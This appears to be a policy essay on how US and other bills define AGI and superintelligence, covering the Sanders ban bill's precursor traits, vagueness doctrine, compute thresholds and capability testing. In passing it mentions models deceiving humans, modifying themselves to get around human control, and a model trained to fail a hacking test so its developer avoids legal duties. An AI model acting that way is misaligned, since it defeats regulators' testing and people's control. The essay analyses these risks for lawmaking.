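Three weeks before the bill, Sanders and Casar released a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that proposed to ban systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Matching people across a broad range of tasks is roughly what most researchers mean by AGI, so the summary described a ban on AGI under the name of superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill's definition covered only a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Removing "match" moved the threshold from AGI to superintelligence, which is also a contested concept.

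The new wording still doesn't specify which humans the system has to beat. A model might do better than the median adult at most tasks and worse than the best specialist at nearly all of them. The phrase "domains or tasks" is also a problem. If a list has 60 tasks in mathematics and 10 in each of four other fields, a model that beats people only at mathematics, but at every task there, beats them at 60% of the tasks but in only one of five domains. Because of the "or", it would apparently be an illegal superintelligence, and a regulator could change that result by choosing a different list.

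The part about destroying humanity doesn't require these comparisons, and hardly anyone would say that a machine with this ability should stay legal. But nobody can test for the ability by letting a system try, so a court would have to infer it from smaller abilities, such as hacking and persuasion, and from how well people could defend themselves. A prohibited system might then become permitted because security had improved, even if the system itself hadn't changed.

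Ordinary usage is little help in deciding which AI systems should trigger legal duties. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that, in the same week as the proposal, President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. A statutory definition overrides ordinary usage, but voters and legislators who hear about a superintelligence ban may have very different machines in mind.

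### Would the bill ban today's AI?

A ban that applied only once superintelligence existed might take effect too late to be enforced. The bill therefore also prohibits systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development, hack into computers by getting around restrictions, deceive humans, modify its own functions, and give "uplift" to people designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

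Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that these traits describe systems already in use. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of them, and deployment includes use inside a company. In their press release, the sponsors described today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the leading laboratories' models would be illegal the day the bill took effect.

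The objection is strong, though one of the traits is less clear than Reason suggests. Reason accepts that people could debate whether the speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but treats "automate" as clear. However, "automate the process" could mean automating all of AI research or any part of it. Software has chosen the settings for training runs for years, which automates part of the process, but no company has yet replaced all its researchers. Anyone who reads the press release as an admission also has to assume that a politician's "can automate research" means the same as the bill's phrase.

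The other traits have similar problems. A poker program deceives humans whenever it bluffs. A model that explains basic chemistry gives some uplift to a person who knows none, but perhaps no more than a library does, and the amount of uplift depends on whether it is measured for a beginner or an expert. Which systems are covered also depends on how the list relates to the phrase "could lead to". If every listed trait counts automatically, the poker program is illegal. If a trait counts only when it could lead to superintelligence in that particular system, the program is legal, but a court has to decide what could lead to superintelligence, which researchers disagree about.

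Casar has offered only a partial answer. In September, two months before Reason's article, he told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. He was right about the pause, which has a compute threshold, but his remarks don't address an objection to the ban on precursors, which has no threshold as Reason describes it. In November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority for the next Congress. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the broader bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once without defining it.

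The sponsors could answer more boldly that they mean to ban some of today's AI. Sanders argues that people racing toward a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the gas, and a law that left every existing model alone would hardly count as braking. This position is coherent, and some employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. But legislators would then be voting on whether to outlaw products that many people use at work, which isn't clear from the bill's title.

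The bill is unlikely to pass soon, since Republicans control Congress. The British government has also rejected a ban, proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. More than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked it to support the ban, but it replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

### When a law can leave the word open

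Other American bills use the same words with much less at stake. PolicySoup's *S. 2604 (119th) Bill Overview* describes a senator's July 2025 proposal that the Secretary of Defense set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The defence act that Congress passed that December created a similar group but named it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. A committee like this can work without an exact definition of AGI. If its members disagree about what AGI means, they can study several possibilities, and they face no criminal penalties for choosing the wrong one.

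The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems for seven years. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to LegisTrack. As LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises it, the bill associates superintelligence with operating autonomously for long periods, matching or exceeding human cognition across most domains, and potentially modifying itself to get around human control.

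This description has the same gaps as the one in the Sanders bill, but they matter less because the duty to take part in testing doesn't depend on anyone finding that superintelligence exists. Under the bill text on congress.wiki, the testing programme is meant to help Congress determine the *potential* for AI systems to reach superintelligence. Officials could report that a model works alone for two days, beats most professionals in some fields and can't alter its own weights, and leave members of Congress to decide how worried to be.

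A vague word does little harm in a law that requires officials to study something, more in a law that imposes costs on companies, and the most in a law that carries prison sentences. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the terms people use for advanced AI, notes that the choice of term has implications for drafting legislation. Aguilera Briones goes further, claiming that nobody can settle a regulatory trigger before defining the category it refers to. He is right about any trigger that uses the word "AGI", but legislators can often choose a different category.

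### Precise rules and open standards

A law can limit drivers to 65 miles per hour, which lawyers call a rule, or tell them to drive at a reasonable speed, which lawyers call a standard. A legislature decides most of what a rule requires in advance, but it leaves much of what a standard requires to police, agencies and courts. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they make most sense when the same situation comes up often. Millions of people drive every day, but only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, so a regulator could realistically examine each of those models separately.

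Rules still give companies much better notice. An engineer can estimate the computation for a training run before it starts, so the company can decide whether to cross the threshold and take on the legal duties. If a law applied to "AGI" instead, the company might spend a billion dollars on a model before learning how the regulator interpreted the term.

A precise threshold helps honest companies plan, but it also makes the rule easier to avoid. Many French firms stay at 49 employees because a long list of legal duties begins at 50. A developer could similarly stop training just before 10^26 operations and get the remaining improvement from better data or letting the model reason for longer. A standard is harder to evade this way because a regulator can look at what the model does.

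Rules also become outdated. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of computers above a fixed speed to certain countries. By 1999 an ordinary Apple desktop exceeded the limit, and Apple advertised the fact. The government soon raised the limit and had to keep raising it. An agency applying a standard such as "computers with serious military value" could have adjusted without rewriting it.

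An agency that can adjust a standard can also abuse it. Officials could decide that a critic's model is AGI and a friend's equally capable model isn't, and because the word has so many respectable definitions, they could defend either decision. An essentially contested concept is easier to abuse than a merely vague one. A vague term such as "fast" gives officials some freedom near the boundary, but "AGI" lets them choose a conception under which nearly every chatbot qualifies or one under which nothing does.

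Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, federal judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. If Congress wants a department to decide what "superintelligence" means, it should say so explicitly in the statute. Otherwise judges will decide, and most of them know less about AI than the department does.

### Can a criminal law be this vague?

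After the federal speed limit ended in 1995, Montana required daytime drivers only to keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed. A police officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving 85 miles per hour on a dry road with little traffic. In 1998 the Montana Supreme Court threw out his conviction and the standard, because drivers couldn't know what speed would break the law and officers could apply it differently. The state then set a limit of 75.

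The court applied Montana's constitution, but the US Constitution has a similar doctrine, usually called *void for vagueness*. A criminal law must let ordinary people understand what it prohibits, and it must not invite arbitrary enforcement. In *Connally v. General Construction* (1926), the Supreme Court described a law as too vague if people of common intelligence must guess at its meaning and differ about how it applies. A law that made it a crime to build "AGI" without defining the term would fit that description.

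A definition helps only if people can apply it. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for violent crimes. That part counted any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury" to someone else. Judges had to imagine how people ordinarily commit a crime and then guess how risky that would be. A test of whether AI "could lead to" superintelligence looks even harder to apply, because judges would have to guess about a technology that nobody has built. Congress would do better to rely on the listed traits alone and set a threshold for each.

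The doctrine is less strict than these cases may suggest. Courts have long upheld criminal convictions under the Sherman Act, which bans restraints of trade in very general language. In *Johnson* itself, the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that ask a jury to judge the risk of a defendant's actual conduct. The Court also tolerates more vagueness in civil rules for businesses, which can hire lawyers and ask an agency for advice. A person whose conduct the law clearly covers usually can't escape by pointing out that other cases are unclear, so a developer that deliberately built a machine to overthrow governments would have a weak vagueness defence.

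Requiring a guilty state of mind also helps, since it protects people who did not know they were close to breaking the law. But the Sanders bill covers reckless violations as well as intentional ones, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Recklessness usually means knowing about a substantial risk and ignoring it. With precursor traits, that could be a substantial risk that one's model has a trait that could lead to something else. A researcher who has read enough warnings about AI might be aware of that risk in any large project.

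The sponsors could fix much of this by reserving prison for people who ignore a published rule or a specific order. The proposed department would announce, for example, that no one may run a model outside a secure facility once it has passed a certain hacking test. People would argue about the choice of test, but they would know what was forbidden.

### Four imaginary systems

Suppose a legislature wants to impose security duties for any AI that can break into a well-defended company network without help. It considers three triggers: the 10^26 threshold, applied to each model; the result of a hacking test that developers must give each model before releasing it; and whether a developer has built "AGI", as an agency understands the word.

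Now consider four systems:

- A *large, weak* model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, mostly on poor data. It writes passable letters and can't hack anything.
- A *small, capable* model took only 5 × 10^24, because its developer trained it on the answers of a stronger model. It can break into the network.
- A *team* consists of 20 models that took 8 × 10^24 operations each. None can break in alone, but they succeed when they divide up the work.
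- An *internal* model took 4 × 10^26 operations and can break in. Its developer uses it for research and doesn't plan to release it.

Under the AGI standard, the result depends on who runs the agency. An official who agrees with Agüera y Arcas would count any broadly useful language model as general, while one who follows the DeepMind group that includes Legg would require ordinary human ability in all ten faculties. None of the four systems would meet the ten-faculty requirement, because none remembers anything from one day to the next.

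| System | Should the duties apply? | Compute threshold | Hacking test before release | AGI, lenient official | AGI, demanding official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, weak | No | **False alarm** | Correct | **False alarm** | Correct |
| Small, capable | Yes | **Miss** | Correct | Correct | **Miss** |
| Team | Yes | **Miss** | **Miss** | Correct | **Miss** |
| Internal | Yes | Correct | **Miss** | Correct | **Miss** |

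The lenient official does best on this list, with one mistake, only because it contains just one harmless system. If it also included 100 customer-service chatbots built on small language models, he would raise 101 false alarms, while the compute threshold would still raise one. The demanding official misses every dangerous system because the systems have poor memories, which doesn't affect whether they can break into a network.

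Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 wouldn't catch the small model or any member of the team. Adding up the team's computation would catch the team, since 20 × 8 × 10^24 is 1.6 × 10^26, but it would also catch a company that runs 20 harmless translation models, one for each language. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators first passed in 2025 also covered models that a developer had trained on a frontier model's output, if the training cost more than $5 million. That could have caught the small model, depending on how much its training cost.

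The hacking test is easier to fix. It missed the team because testers looked at one model at a time, and the internal model because nobody had to test before release. A law could require developers to test systems as people will use them, and before extensive internal use. California already requires large developers to address the risks of using their frontier models internally. The European definition, by contrast, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, so the internal model would arguably fall outside it.

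With both repairs, the hacking test classifies all four systems correctly, partly because the example assumes that the test works. In practice, testers may not find the instructions or software that bring out a model's full ability, and a developer that wants to avoid the duties could train its model to fail the test. Thorough testing is also expensive, so a legislature can't sensibly require it for every chatbot.

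### A cheap test before an expensive one

Legislators can combine these triggers. If a system passed a threshold on an easily measured proxy, such as computation, its developer would need to have it tested. The security duties would depend on the results, and a designated body would revise the proxy as the technology changed.

Suppose developers produce 200 new systems in a year, of which 10 are dangerous. A low compute threshold selects 60 of them, including 9 of the dangerous ones. If the threshold alone imposed legal duties, 51 harmless systems would have to comply. Suppose instead that the threshold only required testing, and that testers recognised 8 of the 9 dangerous systems but wrongly flagged 3 of the 51 harmless ones. The duties would then fall on 11 systems instead of 60.

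But two dangerous systems would now be missed instead of one, because the threshold never selected the first and the testers overlooked the second. Better testing can clear up false alarms, but it can't catch a dangerous system that the threshold never selected, so the threshold has to be low. A low threshold is much easier to justify when crossing it leads to a few weeks of testing rather than permanent duties.

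Adding more triggers for testing would also reduce the number of models that are missed. The law could require a test when a model is trained on a frontier model's output, after a serious incident, or when an employee gives a credible warning. In Europe, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission that a model should be treated as a systemic risk, even if it is below the compute threshold. This kind of trigger gives officials back some discretion, but much less is at stake when they can only order a test.

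The tests should measure the abilities that the duties are meant to address. A system that can break into networks should trigger duties about access and security, and one that can help design a virus should trigger duties about screening users. AI companies' own thresholds already work roughly like this, but the companies choose and can change them. A single score for general intelligence would be a poor substitute because a high score in music shouldn't make up for a low score in hacking, or the reverse.

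Existing laws and proposals contain parts of this design. S. 2938 would require testing and leave most of the consequences to Congress. The Sanders bill uses a compute threshold to trigger federal review, but adds a ban on precursors that applies without any test. The AI Act comes closest to the whole design, because the Commission can change the compute threshold itself. California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them. That is slower, but it gives less power to a department that is hostile to a particular company.

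Whoever revises the thresholds should be able to disagree with the companies about what matters. Aguilera Briones uses the term *definitional sovereignty* for a public institution's ability to contest, certify and revise the categories it has imported. If a small country copies a company's definition of AGI into its law but employs no one who can test a model, the company decides when the law applies. The country could share testers with its neighbors, or at least require the company to pay for an assessor that the government chooses.

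The law also has to specify what happens if the reviewing body does nothing, which the American coup clause did not do. The compute threshold could fall by two-thirds each year unless the body published reasons for keeping or changing it. Developers of ordinary models would then have a reason to demand a review before the threshold reached their models. If the review still came late, most of them would at worst face an unnecessary test.
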